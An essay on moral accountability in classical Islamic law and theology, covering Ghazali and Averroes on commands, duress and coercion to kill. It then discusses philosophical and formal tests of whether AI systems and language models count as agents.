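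Understanding a command takes more than following the words. Al-Āmidī (d. 1233), a later Ashʿarite, says that the hearer must know what he is supposed to do and realise that he has received a command, that it comes from God, whom he has to obey, and that reward and punishment depend on it. Al-Āmidī admits that small children and the insane grasp roughly what people say to them. A three-year-old who stops when his father shouts "Stop!" has understood the word, but not that stopping could be a duty.

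Reason develops gradually and nobody can see it, so jurists use puberty as the sign that a person has enough of it. Some children understand their duties earlier, and al-Āmidī says that God exempts them anyway to make things easier. A boy of eleven may therefore know what he is doing when he steals and still not be accountable for it.

According to Hammad (1987), in *Ghazali's Juristic Treatment of the Shari'ah Rules in al-Mustasfa*, Ghazali also excludes people who are insane, drunk or forgetful. A forgetful man may be rational, but he cannot act on a command he does not have in mind. Sleepers are in the same position. According to a well-known saying of the Prophet, the pen that records people's deeds does not write against a sleeper until he wakes, a child until he grows up, or a madman until he recovers his reason. ʿAbd al-Jabbār could accept this and still regard what a sleeper does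 as the sleeper's own act, because an act can belong to someone without counting against him.

Ghazali's opponents thought drunkards were a counterexample. In the Qur'an, God tells believers not to approach prayer while drunk "until you know what you are saying", so he seems to command people who cannot understand him. Ghazali replies that the verse predates the ban on alcohol and means that people should not get drunk shortly before prayer. Similarly, an Arabic saying against approaching the night prayer with a full stomach means that people should eat less beforehand.

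Yet Ghazali holds a drunk man responsible if he divorces his wife or injures someone. Hammad's explanation is that the man brought these acts about himself. That would also be true of a madman who injured someone, so the better explanation is probably that the drunk man could have obeyed the command not to drink. Al-Badarin (2019), in *Shurūṭ al-qātil fī ʿuqūbat al-qiṣāṣ*, a study of when a killer is liable to execution, gives a condition that fits this explanation, exempting a killer who was drunk through no fault of his own, such as a man whose host had secretly put wine in his juice.

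People can also owe compensation without being to blame. Alaghbri quotes a rule that if a child or an animal destroys something, the child's guardian or the animal's owner must replace it. After an accidental killing, the killer's relatives traditionally paid blood money to the victim's family, although most of those relatives had nothing to do with the death. So a court's decision about who pays is poor evidence of who acted or whether they acted wrongly.

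### A push and a threat

Suppose someone throws a man off a roof, and he lands on a passer-by and kills her. The man has not done anything. He did not choose to fall, and no command could have stopped him in mid-air. Now suppose someone holds a sword to the man's throat and orders him to kill the passer-by. He understands the order, considers what will happen if he refuses, and kills her. The first case is involuntary movement (*iḍṭirār*), and the second is duress (*ikrāh*).

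In *al-Mustaṣfā*, Ghazali reports that the Muʿtazilites thought God could not hold someone accountable for an act done under duress, because the person has no option but to do it. Ghazali replies that a man with a sword at his throat can still refuse, so he has a duty to refuse an order to kill a Muslim, even though he will be killed for it. A falling man has no such duty, because he could not carry it out.

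Al-Baqillani, whom Alaghbri quotes, reached the same conclusion in a different way. He argued that someone who divorces his wife, sells his property or denies his faith under duress knows what he is doing and intends it, so he is as accountable as anyone else. He also thought that threats affect only outward behaviour, since nobody can force another person to believe, love or will something. If so, a man who signs a contract at swordpoint wills the signing himself, although the threat is his reason for doing it.

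Baqillani then considers the objection that a man under duress cannot do otherwise. He agrees, but says the same is true of everyone. Like other Ashʿarites, he holds that a power exists only together with its act, so nobody has the power to abandon an act while doing it. The inability to do otherwise therefore cannot distinguish a person under duress from a free one.

The problem with this argument is that the falling man cannot do otherwise either. Baqillani can still say that the man is not accountable because he does not intend to land on anyone. But then accountability depends only on knowledge and intention, and the ability to refuse is irrelevant. Ghazali does treat that ability as relevant, since he says that the man under the sword must refuse *because* he can.

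A man under duress can be accountable without having done wrong. Muslim jurists allow someone to deny his faith in words to save his life, provided he remains a believer at heart, but they do not allow him to kill an innocent person. Both rulings assume that he can choose what to do. A threat can change his duty without making him less of an agent.

A person can also do his duty under duress without obeying God. Suppose a bully makes a man pray by threatening to beat him. Ghazali says that an act counts as obedience only if the person does it because of the command. If the man prays only to avoid a beating, he has obeyed the bully and not God, although his prayer looks correct to anyone watching.

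### If A makes B kill C

Suppose A threatens to kill B unless B kills C, and B does it. In Islamic law, the family of someone killed deliberately can demand the killer's execution, which jurists call retaliation. The judge has to decide whether C's family can demand the execution of A, B, or both.

Averroes begins with the easier case, in which A tells B to kill C but neither threatens B nor has authority over him. Most jurists would execute B and give A a lesser punishment, though some would execute both. When A can enforce his order, Averroes finds three opinions. Abu Hanifa, Malik and al-Shafiʿi founded three of the main legal schools, and Dawud founded a school that kept to the literal wording of the sources.

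| Liable to execution | Jurists | Reasons |
|---|---|---|
| A only, with a lesser punishment for B | Abu Hanifa, Dawud, and al-Shafiʿi in one of his two opinions | Duress cancels many duties; B resembles a tool that cannot speak |
| B only | Al-Shafiʿi in his other opinion | B still chose; A is a killer only by metaphor |
| Both | Malik | Duress does not excuse B; A is not excused by having left the blow to someone else |

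Averroes says that B partly resembles a person who chooses and partly resembles someone overcome by a greater force, like a man who falls from a height or is carried off by the wind. This explains why jurists disagreed, but the second comparison is weak because B, unlike the falling man, decides what happens to C, even though neither wanted to be in his situation.

The argument that A is a killer only by metaphor is consistent with Ghazali's claim that a man thrown into a fire is killed by the man who threw him, although it seems to reverse it. The fire had no will, so it could not be the killer, but B has a will and can be. Jurists who execute only A have to ignore this difference and treat B as an instrument, like the fire.

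Those who hold only the coercer responsible could appeal to Averroes's own principle that people attribute an act to its first mover and never to the instrument. If A threatens B into killing someone and B is A's instrument, then A alone is the killer. But Averroes belonged to the school of Malik, which holds that both men should be executed. He can accept both the principle and this ruling only if a person who gives in to a threat is more than an instrument, and he cannot tell from the principle when that is so.

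Malik's followers argued from the case of a starving man. Everyone agrees that he may not kill and eat another person, even if he will otherwise die. B also kills an innocent person to save his own life, so he should have no better excuse. This seems right about whether B acted wrongly. However, a court can punish A for C's death even if it spares B, while nobody else is to blame for what the starving man does. That might make sparing B more acceptable to C's family, but it does not give B a better reason to kill C.

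### What execution is for

Under Malik's ruling, two people are executed for one killing. *Bidāyat al-mujtahid* defends this in a passage about groups. Most jurists would execute everyone who took part in a killing, and the caliph ʿUmar reportedly said that if all the people of Sanaa had conspired to kill one man, he would have executed them all. Dawud's school and a few others disagreed. The majority argued that retaliation is meant to prevent killing, citing the Qur'anic verse that there is life for people in retaliation. If groups were exempt, they reasoned, anyone who wanted to commit murder could escape execution by finding an accomplice.

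Averroes notes a good objection to this. Potential murderers would have an incentive to kill in groups only if the court executed nobody. The law would still deter them if the court executed the one member whose blow most probably caused the death.

Deterrence is also a poor reason to execute B. He knows that if he refuses, A will kill him at once. A law that threatens to execute him later gives him little reason to refuse, because he would rather face a trial than certain death. Executing A makes much more sense, since A was under no threat and might have left B alone if he had expected to die for it. Malik therefore needs another reason for executing B, such as that C had as much right to live as B did. (A believer might also fear punishment after death more than A's sword, but that is God's threat and not the court's.)

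Deterrence works only on people who can take a punishment into account before they act. This gives lawmakers a reason to exempt infants and the insane without asking whether they could have acted differently. But deterrence does not explain why a law should require intention, because executing people for accidents might make everyone more careful.

The jurists required intention, although a court can only infer it. Averroes tells of Qatada, who threw a sword at his son and hit him in the leg, and the son bled to death. ʿUmar did not execute Qatada, but took a hundred camels from him and gave them to the dead man's brother. Most jurists thought the killing was deliberate, because it would have been if a stranger had thrown the sword. They thought ʿUmar spared Qatada because a father has a claim on his son.

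Malik thought ʿUmar had not treated the killing as fully deliberate. Only God knows people's intentions, so a judge has to go by what is likely, and a father who loves his son and is entitled to discipline him probably did not mean to kill him. A stranger who did the same would not get the benefit of the doubt. But if a father lays his son on the ground and cuts his throat, Malik would have him executed, because no one disciplines a child that way.

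Jurists also used "intentional" in a sense that depends on age. *Origins of Muhammadan Jurisprudence* (1950) quotes an argument from the early jurists of Iraq about an adult and a child who hold a sword together and kill a man with a single blow. They argued that if the adult's part is intentional and the child's part accidental, one would have to say which part of the blow was intentional and which was accidental. The puzzle arises only because the law classes the child's act as an accident. In the ordinary sense of the word, the child may have intended the man's death as much as the adult did.

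### Commands nobody can obey

The Muʿtazilites applied a principle from everyday justice to God. A master is unjust if he orders a man to fetch water and beats him for failing when the man cannot walk. They argued that God is never unjust but does punish people for disobeying him, so those people must have been able to obey.

Al-Ashʿari denied that God's commands are limited in this way. Hammad reports three of his arguments. First, believers in the Qur'an ask God not to burden them with what they cannot bear, which would be pointless if God could never do so. Second, God says "Be stones or iron", which no one can do. Third, God told Muhammad that one of his enemies, Abu Jahl, would never believe him. Abu Jahl still had a duty to believe everything that Muhammad reported from God, so he had a duty to believe that he would not believe, which seems impossible.

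Ghazali disagrees with the founder of his school and says that commanding the impossible is impossible. To command something is to ask for it, and the hearer must be able to conceive of what he is asked to do. One can command a man to move, but not to obey a meaningless word. Nor can one command a tree to sew, or blackness to turn into movement. Ghazali thus reaches the same conclusion as the Muʿtazilites without having to say that God would be unjust to command the impossible.

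But Ghazali's reason does not cover all the cases. A man who cannot walk understands what "Walk!" means, and so does someone whose master orders him to be in two cities at once. Ghazali does require that the person be capable of the act, and he cites a verse in which God charges no soul beyond its capacity. The verse shows that God does not make such demands, but not that they would fail to be commands.

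Ghazali answers al-Ashʿari's first argument by saying that the believers ask God to spare them very hard duties, not impossible ones. As for Abu Jahl, nothing prevented him from believing. He had the evidence and rejected it out of envy and stubbornness. God's knowledge of what he would do did not make him do it.

This is a sensible answer, but earlier in the *Revival* Ghazali had used both the verse and Abu Jahl to support al-Ashʿari's view. The answer also fits awkwardly with Ghazali's account of choice, in which a person's judgement and will arise by necessity. If Abu Jahl's envy made his disbelief inevitable, he could have believed only in the sense that he had the intelligence and the evidence and lacked only the willingness.

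Ghazali thinks people can have a duty to do something they cannot do immediately. For example, he thinks unbelievers have a duty to pray, although their prayers are not valid until they become Muslims. Followers of Abu Hanifa found this inconceivable, and pointed out that converts do not have to make up the prayers they missed. Ghazali replies that in the Qur'an the people in hell say they are there partly because they did not pray. An unbeliever can convert and then pray, so prayer is within his power, just as swimming across a river is within the power of someone who must first walk to the bank.

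Ghazali's opponents offered one more case, in which a man is standing in the middle of a field where he has no right to be. God forbids him to stay, but also forbids him to trample the owner's crops, which he will do whichever way he goes. Ghazali calls this sophistry, because any jurist would tell the man to leave by the least harmful route. He is right about what the man should do now. But if the man knew the field was not his when he walked in, he might still be to blame for the crops he tramples on his way out, just as a man who chose to get drunk is to blame for what he does afterwards.

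### The child in heaven

Most Ashʿarites answered the argument from justice by denying that God has any obligations. Ghazali says in *Moderation in Belief* that an act is obligatory for someone if he would suffer harm by not doing it, and that nothing can harm God. In *al-Mustaṣfā* he distinguishes several meanings of "good". People call an act good when it serves their purposes, so a king's murder is good for his enemies and bad for his supporters. They also call an act good when the person doing it is entitled to, and in that sense everything God does is good.

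The Muʿtazilites thought that some acts, such as lying, are bad in themselves. Ghazali imagines someone who knows where a prophet is hiding and lies to an assassin looking for him. The lie is a duty, so Ghazali concludes that lying is not bad in itself. A Muʿtazilite might reply that lying is bad unless it prevents something worse. It is also harder to think of circumstances that would make it just to punish someone for being unable to walk than ones that would justify a lie.

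The Ashʿarites used a story against Muʿtazilites who said that God must do what is best for each person. According to tradition, al-Ashʿari put it to his Muʿtazilite teacher al-Jubbāʾī, and Ghazali retells it. A child and an adult both die as Muslims and go to heaven, where the adult has the higher place. The child asks why, and God answers that the adult earned it by years of obedience. The child complains that he would have done the same if God had let him live. God replies that the child would have grown up to be a sinner, so it was best for him to die young. The people in hell then cry out, asking why God did not let them die as children too, since they would gladly have accepted the child's lower place.

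The Muʿtazilites could say that God owed the people in hell only a fair chance, which they wasted. But then they would have to explain why the child did not get that chance. If an early death was a kindness to him, it would have been a greater kindness to the people in hell. So the story is a serious problem for the view that God must do the best for everyone.

The people in hell complain that God let them live long enough to go wrong, not that they were unable to believe, so their complaint does not answer the argument about punishment. Someone could give up the idea that God must do what is best for each person and still hold that it is unjust to punish people for what they cannot avoid.

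Averroes thinks the Ashʿarite reply has unacceptable consequences. In the *Exposition of the Methods of Proof*, he rejects the idea that nothing is just or unjust in itself, because it would imply that even unbelief is wrong only because the religious law forbids it. He accepts that God created some people with natures that tend towards error, but argues that God could have avoided this only by not creating a kind of being in which good greatly outweighs evil. Fire is similar, since it is very useful but occasionally destroys something it should not.

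This may explain why a good God would make a world with wrongdoers in it, but it does not explain why they deserve to suffer, given that nobody thinks a fire deserves punishment for burning down a house.

### Why commands have a point

According to Hammad, Ghazali compares the link between disobedience and punishment in the next life to other regular connections, such as those between medicine and healing or a blow and pain. These connections can fail. A soldier in a fierce battle may not feel a wound, and God may forgive a person in whom he sees good qualities. Medicine was one of Ghazali's favourite comparisons in ethics, and Vasalou (2022) uses it in *Ethics as Medicine* to interpret his views on virtue and moral education.

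If punishment is like this, asking why God punishes people whose acts have causes is like asking why poison harms people who had a reason to drink it. But poison also harms a baby who swallows it, while God exempts babies from punishment. Punishment therefore depends on whether the person understood what he was doing, which makes it much more like a judgement than the effect of a drug. Medicine benefits the patient, but it is hard to see how endless punishment could benefit anyone. Rayan asks why an unbeliever should suffer for something he was compelled to do, and notes that Ghazali found the subject hard to understand and harder to explain.

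The comparison with medicine works better for commands. A doctor's warning can lead a patient to stop drinking wine, just as the news of the pirates led the merchant to go by land. God's commands can influence people in the same way. Fewer people would have done what the commands require if nobody had received them.

Averroes argues similarly in the *Exposition*. If people had no ability to act, he says, commanding them would be like commanding stones, so accountability requires ability as much as it requires reason. There would also be no point in farming, navigation or medicine, which people practise to bring about good things and prevent bad ones. A farmer still waters his field even though God has decreed how much wheat it will produce, because the watering is part of how the wheat grows.

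These answers explain why it makes sense to command and threaten people. But threats also work on horses, and neither Ghazali nor Averroes thinks that horses have duties. A horse can learn that it will suffer if it stops, but it cannot understand that someone with authority has told it not to.

### Will, alternatives and commands

Responsibility for an act could depend on whether the person willed it, could have avoided it, or was able to understand and follow a command when doing it. Usually all three are true. When a sane adult robs a shop, he wants to rob it, could have stayed at home, and knows that stealing is forbidden. To see which condition matters, we need cases where an act meets some of these conditions but not others.

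For the jurists, responsibility requires more than willing an act and having an alternative. A five-year-old boy who pushes his brother into a well to take his toy wills the push, and nothing makes him do it. The jurists still exempt him from the responsibility an adult would bear, because he cannot yet understand what a command is and why he should obey it.

Suppose a court orders a debtor to stay in his house overnight. He stays because of the order, not knowing that a neighbour has bolted the door from outside. He could not have left, but he has obeyed the court, and he meets Ghazali's condition that a person must intend to comply. Obedience therefore does not seem to require the ability to do otherwise.

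An obstacle can still limit what someone is to blame for, even if he never finds out about it. A watchman hears someone calling for help and decides to stay in bed, not knowing that his door is jammed and he could not have got out. On Ghazali's principles, he had no duty to reach the caller, since this was impossible. But he could have got up and tried the door, and he is to blame for not doing so.

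B, who killed C to save his own life, had a will, an alternative and a full understanding of the command not to kill. None of these, even together, settles how severely to punish a person, since the jurists still disagreed about him. They disagreed about how much it is fair to demand of someone, and Malik was arguing about this when he made the comparison with the starving man.

The case of Abu Jahl shows that being open to commands must mean being able to understand them and act on them, whether or not a person does so. If it required actually responding to them, every sinner would have an excuse, because his sin would prove that he had not responded. This brings back the idea of an alternative, but in a weaker form. Abu Jahl was able to obey in the sense that only his own unwillingness stood in his way. The falling man could not avoid hitting the passer-by even in this sense, because he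 would have hit him however unwilling he was.

In *al-Mustaṣfā*, Ghazali holds that a person is accountable because he can understand and follow commands. His will matters because it shows which of his bodily movements are responses to a command, and his abilities limit what anyone can ask of him. Averroes says less about understanding, but he also names reason and ability as the conditions of accountability. Neither can require that a person could have chosen differently given all the same causes, because both think the will follows from causes the person did not choose. A Muʿtazilite would say that the possibility of choosing differently in this way is what matters when the punishment is hell. Deterrence and the comparison with medicine do not answer him, since they show only that threatening people does some good.

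## Whether AI systems are agents

Ghazali thought that stones have no duties because they cannot understand commands. A language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text to predict what comes next, is as lifeless as a stone, but it often does what people tell it to do. If someone asks it to book a train, it may compare timetables, pick a seat and pay. Whether it does these things in the same sense as a human travel agent depends on what counts as doing something. Two twentieth-century philosophers gave influential answers, and computer scientists have since proposed formal tests.

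### Davidson and Dennett

Donald Davidson held that people act for reasons, and that a reason is a desire and a belief that together cause the action. *Active Inference* (Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with someone who turns on a light because she wants to eat and believes the fridge is in the kitchen. Her desire and belief make it sensible to turn on the light, but Davidson also required that they cause her to do it. She may know the light will wake her flatmate, and even want to wake him, without turning it on for that reason.

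Davidson noticed that a desire and a belief can cause a movement without making it an intentional action. He imagined a climber who wants to be rid of the weight of a man on his rope and believes that loosening his grip would do it. This desire and belief unnerve him so much that his hand goes slack, and he drops the man unintentionally. For an action to be intentional, a reason must therefore cause it in the right way, and Davidson doubted that anyone could say exactly what that way is.

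On this account, whether a program acts depends on what happens inside it. Some older programs contained explicit lists of beliefs, desires and intentions and computed what to do from them. *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty* (Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues, 2023) points out that one can read such a program's intentions in its code. Programs that learn from data have no such lists, so to show that a language model acts in Davidson's sense, one has to find states in it that represent the world and a goal, and then show that these states produce its behavior.

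Wilson and colleagues describe a kind of program that moves through a T-shaped maze, where it may find cheese or receive a shock. It stores probabilities for where things are and separate preferences about what it will observe, and combines the two to select its moves. An observer can trace any move back through these steps, so the stored states clearly cause the moves. It is less clear whether the number representing a preference for cheese is a desire. A programmer can label a variable "desire" in any program, and Davidson does not specify in his account how much a state must resemble a human desire to count as one.

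Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance" is a way of predicting what a system will do without examining its internal workings. One works out what the system ought to believe and want, and expects it to do whatever would be sensible given those beliefs and desires. In his view, anything "usefully and voluminously predictable" in this way is an intentional system. A person playing chess against a computer can't calculate what its code will do, but she can expect it to take her queen if she leaves it undefended. One can also say that a thermostat believes the room is too cold, though this adds little for anyone who knows how thermostats work.

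Dennett's and Davidson's accounts disagree about programs that behave alike but work differently. Suppose one chess program compares possible moves, while another looks up a good reply in an impossibly large table. The two are equally predictable from the intentional stance, so both count as intentional systems by Dennett's criterion. Davidson could say that only the first has anything like a reason for its moves, because nothing in the second represents winning as a goal.

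### Whether a program can have free will

In *Can AI systems have free will?*, the philosopher Christian List (2025) develops Dennett's approach into an argument that programs could have free will. List treats success in explaining a system as evidence that it is an agent, whereas Dennett sometimes treats that success as what makes it an agent. List compares this evidence to a driving licence, which is a good sign that someone can drive but is not the ability itself. He proposes that anything has free will if it is an intentional agent, has alternative possibilities and has causal control over its actions. He thinks people already use these conditions when they excuse a sleepwalker who hurts someone.

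An intentional agent pursues goals based on its beliefs and desires. For List, a belief represents how things are, and a desire represents how they should be or ranks possible outcomes. Neither has to involve feelings, so he thinks something could have free will without being conscious.

Critics object that language models do not have even these thin beliefs. A model may answer the same question differently when someone rephrases it, which suggests that it has no settled view. Emily Bender and her colleagues called such programs "stochastic parrots", meaning that they string words together by statistical fit. List replies, drawing on Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann, that although training adjusts a model only to predict text, representing the world accurately may help it to do so, just as accurate beliefs help an investor who cares only about money. On this view, we have to investigate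 models to find out whether they have beliefs.

List cites a 2023 study in which Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark found units inside language models that reliably tracked places and dates. These representations remained stable when the researchers reworded the prompts. This is evidence of something like beliefs about geography and history. But a model could have a stable representation of where Toronto is without having a stable belief about which day its user wants to go there.

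List argues for the second condition from how we explain choices. A political scientist who explains why a woman voted for one party assumes that she could have voted for another. Similarly, people who ask why a self-driving car drove through a junction want to know why it did that instead of stopping. List concludes that if we need to explain a program as an agent, we have to assume that it has alternatives too.

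This conclusion seems too quick. A chess program may compare forty moves, and an explanation of its choice will mention some of the ones it rejected, even if its code allowed only one result. List answers that what is possible depends on how much detail a description includes. A complete description of a computer's electrical state may leave only one possible next state. A description of what the system believes and wants omits most of this detail, so it fits many electrical states, some of which may lead to one action and some to another. Both actions are then possible at the level of beliefs and desires, which List thinks is the level that matters for free will.

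The same reasoning applies to a die in a cup. "Someone is shaking the die hard" is compatible with all six results, although the exact motion of the die and cup may determine which one comes up. List can say that the die has no alternatives in the relevant sense because it is not an agent. That is fair, but then it is mainly the first condition, agency, that rules out the die. Ghazali would also object that the question was whether this particular system could have held back, given everything about it, rather than whether some system with the same beliefs and desires could have.

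List therefore agrees with Ghazali that a free agent needs alternatives, and with Avicenna that a free act can have determining causes. He also thinks that a free choice can be entirely predictable. In his example, his friends know that he won't order alcohol in a restaurant because he dislikes it, but he still has a choice.

Causal control, the third condition, concerns which states make a difference to what a system does. Suppose a committee member intends to vote yes and raises her arm. Without that intention, she would have kept her arm down, and with it, she would have raised her arm even if the circumstances had been slightly different. The exact state of every cell in her brain does not make a difference in this way, because she would have raised her arm even if a few cells had been in a different state. A delivery robot might be similar. If someone changes its stored destination,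 it takes another route, whereas changing one digit elsewhere in its memory may not affect the route. The destination would then be a more informative explanation of the robot's movements than the complete contents of its memory.

ʿAbd al-Jabbār's test of motives relied on much the same idea, and the Ashʿarite reply to it applies here too. An occasionalist could accept that the woman's intention makes a difference in List's sense, because God would not normally have raised her arm without it. List's condition can therefore help distinguish a raised arm from a tremor, but it does not settle whether created things produce anything.

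### The objection that programs are only mechanisms

List rejects the objection that programs are really only mechanisms that it is useful to describe as if they had goals, because people are mechanisms too. Dennett described the human body as about a hundred trillion cells, each of them a mindless mechanism. If that does not prevent people from being agents, running on circuits does not prevent a program from being one. Software engineers likewise talk about what an application does, since they could not do their work if they had to describe everything in terms of electric currents. List attributes free will to the whole AI system and not to the computer it runs on, just as we attribute it to a person and not to her brain.

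This answers the objection, but it doesn't show that any program is an agent. List says his aim is to set out the criteria, not to settle whether existing systems meet them. He excludes thermostats and chess computers because we can explain them at least as well without mentioning choices. A fixed rule that takes each position to the next is enough to explain a chess computer. If a system is so complex that no such explanation is practical, List thinks we may have good reason to regard it as an agent.

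But what is practical depends on us. Suppose engineers invent a tool that lets them use a language model's circuits to predict everything it does. The model has not changed, so it cannot have lost its free will. List can say that only our evidence has changed. But then our earlier need for the intentional stance was weak evidence of free will, because it may have reflected only our inability to follow a long calculation.

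Sven Nyholm denies that machines act on their own. Because people start, supervise and manage them, he thinks we should speak of collaborations between humans and robots. List replies that a system that waits for instructions may still make choices once it starts, just as an animal that hibernates is an agent when it is awake. His reply seems right about systems that are idle between tasks, but it doesn't address the worry that their goals come from somebody else. However, an employee is no less an agent because her manager assigns her work.

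*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (Dias Ferreira, 2026) sets a stricter standard than List does. It requires an agent to have perception, intent, a way of weighing what matters in its situation, constraints on what it may do, and feedback. If any of these is entirely missing, the system is not an agent, however capable it is. A language model with a memory, tools and the ability to plan could still fail this standard, for example because it has no lasting commitments.

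A system that acts only when told can meet this minimum, but Dias Ferreira thinks fuller agency includes judging whether to act at all. He imagines a personal assistant program that receives, within a short time, a critical warning from its user's workplace, family messages about a school event, and an alert that the user has not moved for hours. Even if the program could handle each one, it would still have to judge which justifies an interruption and which can wait.

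Ghazali also thought that an agent must be able to hold back. But Dias Ferreira's list seems to describe a good assistant better than it describes the minimum requirements for being an agent. A man who recognises no limits on what he may do is still an agent, though a dangerous one.

### Acting differently in a different world

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) define agents as systems that would behave differently if their actions affected the world differently. This test does not start from beliefs. A rock of the right size can block a pipe as well as any plug, but it would not change if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets its prices to make a profit would change them if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

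Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares in a row. It can go left or right, but the floor is icy, and a quarter of the time it slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. If the mouse tries to go right, it gets the cheese either by reaching the right square when the cheese is there or by slipping left when the cheese is on the left, so its chance is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70. If it tries to go left, its chance is 0.30.

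An experimenter could instead usually put the cheese on the left, or make the ice so slippery that the mouse goes the wrong way three-quarters of the time. After either change alone, trying to go left gives the mouse a 0.70 chance of reaching the cheese. A real mouse could learn this over many trials and switch direction. A clockwork mouse that always tried to go right would have done equally well before the change, but it would not switch.

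The test can also show what the mouse wants. Suppose the experimenter gives it cheese equally often wherever it ends up. If the mouse then stops responding to changes in the ice, it cared about its position only as a way of getting cheese.

Whether a system passes the test depends on what one counts as part of it. If someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat still turns it on when the room is cold, and so fails the test. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known the heater would cool the room, so the thermostat and the process that created it pass the test together. Kenton and colleagues say that, similarly, for most programs that learn by trial and error, the training process is an agent but the finished program is not, because it no longer adapts. Ghazali reasoned similarly when he credited the honeycomb's design to God and not to the bee.

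A language model might do better than these programs without further training. If it is told in its instructions that the commands for opening and closing a valve have been swapped, and it then uses the right one, it has adapted to a change in what its actions do. But it might fail to adapt to some other change. Fabre's wasps also looked sensible until he moved the cricket. A single success shows only that the model responds to the effects of its actions in that respect.

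The result also depends on what the researchers choose to measure. If they left the cheese out of their description, the mouse would appear to want to be on the right for its own sake. The method also has trouble with agents who share a goal. Kenton and colleagues found that it classes a human and a robot as a single agent when they have the same goal. It might do the same with two men who push a victim into a fire together.

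### The intention quotient

Cano Córdoba and colleagues ask a narrower question, which is whether a system's behaviour is evidence that it intended a particular outcome. They compare the probability that the system will bring the outcome about with the highest and lowest probabilities that any allowed way of behaving would give from the same situation. The result is the *intention quotient*:

intention quotient = (actual − worst) / (best − worst)

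"Best" here means most likely to produce the outcome, even if the outcome is a crash. Suppose the best possible behaviour gives a 0.95 chance of reaching a goal, the worst gives 0.15, and the system's own behaviour gives 0.75. The quotient is (0.75 − 0.15) / (0.95 − 0.15) = 0.60 / 0.80 = 0.75, which places the system three-quarters of the way from the worst behaviour to the best.

The denominator, 0.80 in this example, is the *scope of agency*, which measures how much the outcome depended on what the system did. When the scope is very small, even a high quotient is weak evidence, so the researchers judge a whole sequence of events by averaging the quotients and giving more weight to moments with a larger scope. If a system scores 0.75 when the scope is 0.80 and 0.25 when it is 0.20, the weighted average is 0.65, compared with an unweighted average of 0.50.

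The quotient is undefined for fire. Suppose a flame touching dry cotton has a 0.98 chance of burning it. A flame can behave in only one way, so its best, worst and actual chances are all 0.98, and the calculation gives 0 / 0. A quotient of zero would be evidence that the fire was not trying to burn the cotton, but because the fire has no scope of agency, its behaviour is no evidence either way.

The scope of agency compares a system with others that might have been in its place, so it does not quite measure the ability to hold back that Ghazali required. If a car's program always makes it speed up at a crossing, that car cannot hold back, but the scope can still be large because a car with a different program could have braked.

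Cano Córdoba (2025), in *Towards Responsible AI*, applies the measure to a simulated accident in which a car hits a pedestrian at a crossing. A puddle makes the road slippery, and a parked truck blocks the car's view. The comparison leaves out cars that stop when no pedestrian is within 15 metres, since it would be unfair to expect a car to be that cautious. Cano Córdoba counts a quotient of at least 0.75 as evidence of intention and one of 0.25 or less as evidence against it, provided the scope is at least 0.5. He calls these thresholds reasonable but arbitrary.

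In the original accident the quotient was 0.73, but the scope was only 0.18, because on such a slippery road the car could do little to change the outcome. He therefore generated similar accidents with changes such as a less slippery road or no truck in the way. He tested three cars, each with a different program.

| Car's program | Accidents compared | Scope of agency | Intention quotient |
|---|---|---|---|
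| Hits the pedestrian when it gets the chance | 21 | 0.52 | 0.86 |
| Ignores the pedestrian | 100 | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| Drives cautiously | 26 | 0.50 | 0.14 |

The measure ranked the cars as one would hope. Its result was inconclusive for the car that ignored the pedestrian, which also seems reasonable, because that car was reckless without aiming at anyone. But Cano Córdoba wrote the programs himself to illustrate the method, and he notes that a proper validation would compare the results with people's judgements about intention.

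He also describes a case in which the measure would mislead. A car that misreads speed limit signs of 30 as 80 drives at 80 wherever the limit is 30. It would appear to be breaking the limit intentionally, although it is trying to obey. The quotient depends only on behaviour, whereas on Davidson's account we would also need to know what the car took the limit to be. Kenton and colleagues' rock raises another difficulty. Compared with rocks of other sizes, it blocks the pipe as well as any of them could, so it gets the highest possible score. We can tell that this is an accident by asking what the rock would do in a wider pipe.

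### Experiments on language models

A language model that fails at a task may have been unable to do it, or it may not have used the abilities it had. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) tries to separate the two. It defines goal-directedness by how far a model uses its capabilities towards a given goal. Suppose a model can measure a block accurately when that is its only task, and can also tell which of two numbers is larger. If it measures carelessly when asked to find the tallest block, it has failed to use an ability it has.

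The researchers tested models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI on four main tasks that required them to combine several capabilities. Most of the models were not fully goal-directed. This does not show that they had no goals, since people also put less effort into tasks than they could. A model might also do well on each part of a task separately but fail the whole because it lacks the further skill of combining them, which would be a shortfall of ability.

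*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) examines how a single language model agent responds when its task changes. The researchers first tested its basic abilities, so as not to mistake an inability for the lack of a goal. They then altered the task in ways that left it equally hard, as turning a maze on its side would. The agent still performed well after these changes. It also coped with intermediate goals, which are worth reaching only because they help with something else, as a key is worth getting only to open a door.

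These results suggest that the agent was pursuing the goal and not just repeating a familiar series of moves. But it was also sensitive to features that looked like goals and had nothing to do with the task. This makes it harder to say which goal explains a particular move, and both Dennett's approach and List's require us to say this. It does not prove that the agent had no goal of its own, since a person can be distracted too.

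The same study tested whether probes, small programs for reading particular information from a model's internal activity, could recover information about the goal before and after the model had reasoned about what to do. This is closer to what Davidson's account requires than a test of behaviour alone. But a probe can find information that the model never uses. To show that a representation of the goal caused a move, researchers would have to change the representation and see whether the model then moved differently.

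### What Averroes and Ghazali would require

None of these papers makes the following comparison. In Averroes's broad sense, an agent only has to make something else actual. A robot that stacks boxes does this, and it is separate from the boxes, so it is an agent for the same reason that fire is, whether or not it has goals. The two formal tests therefore don't suit this sense of the word, because fire fails the causal test and has no intention quotient, yet it is one of Averroes's standard examples of an agent.

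Averroes would also ask whether the robot is someone's instrument, since he says that people attribute an act to the first mover. The tests do not show whether it is, because a robot could adapt perfectly to every change in its surroundings while still acting entirely in the service of the person who switched it on.

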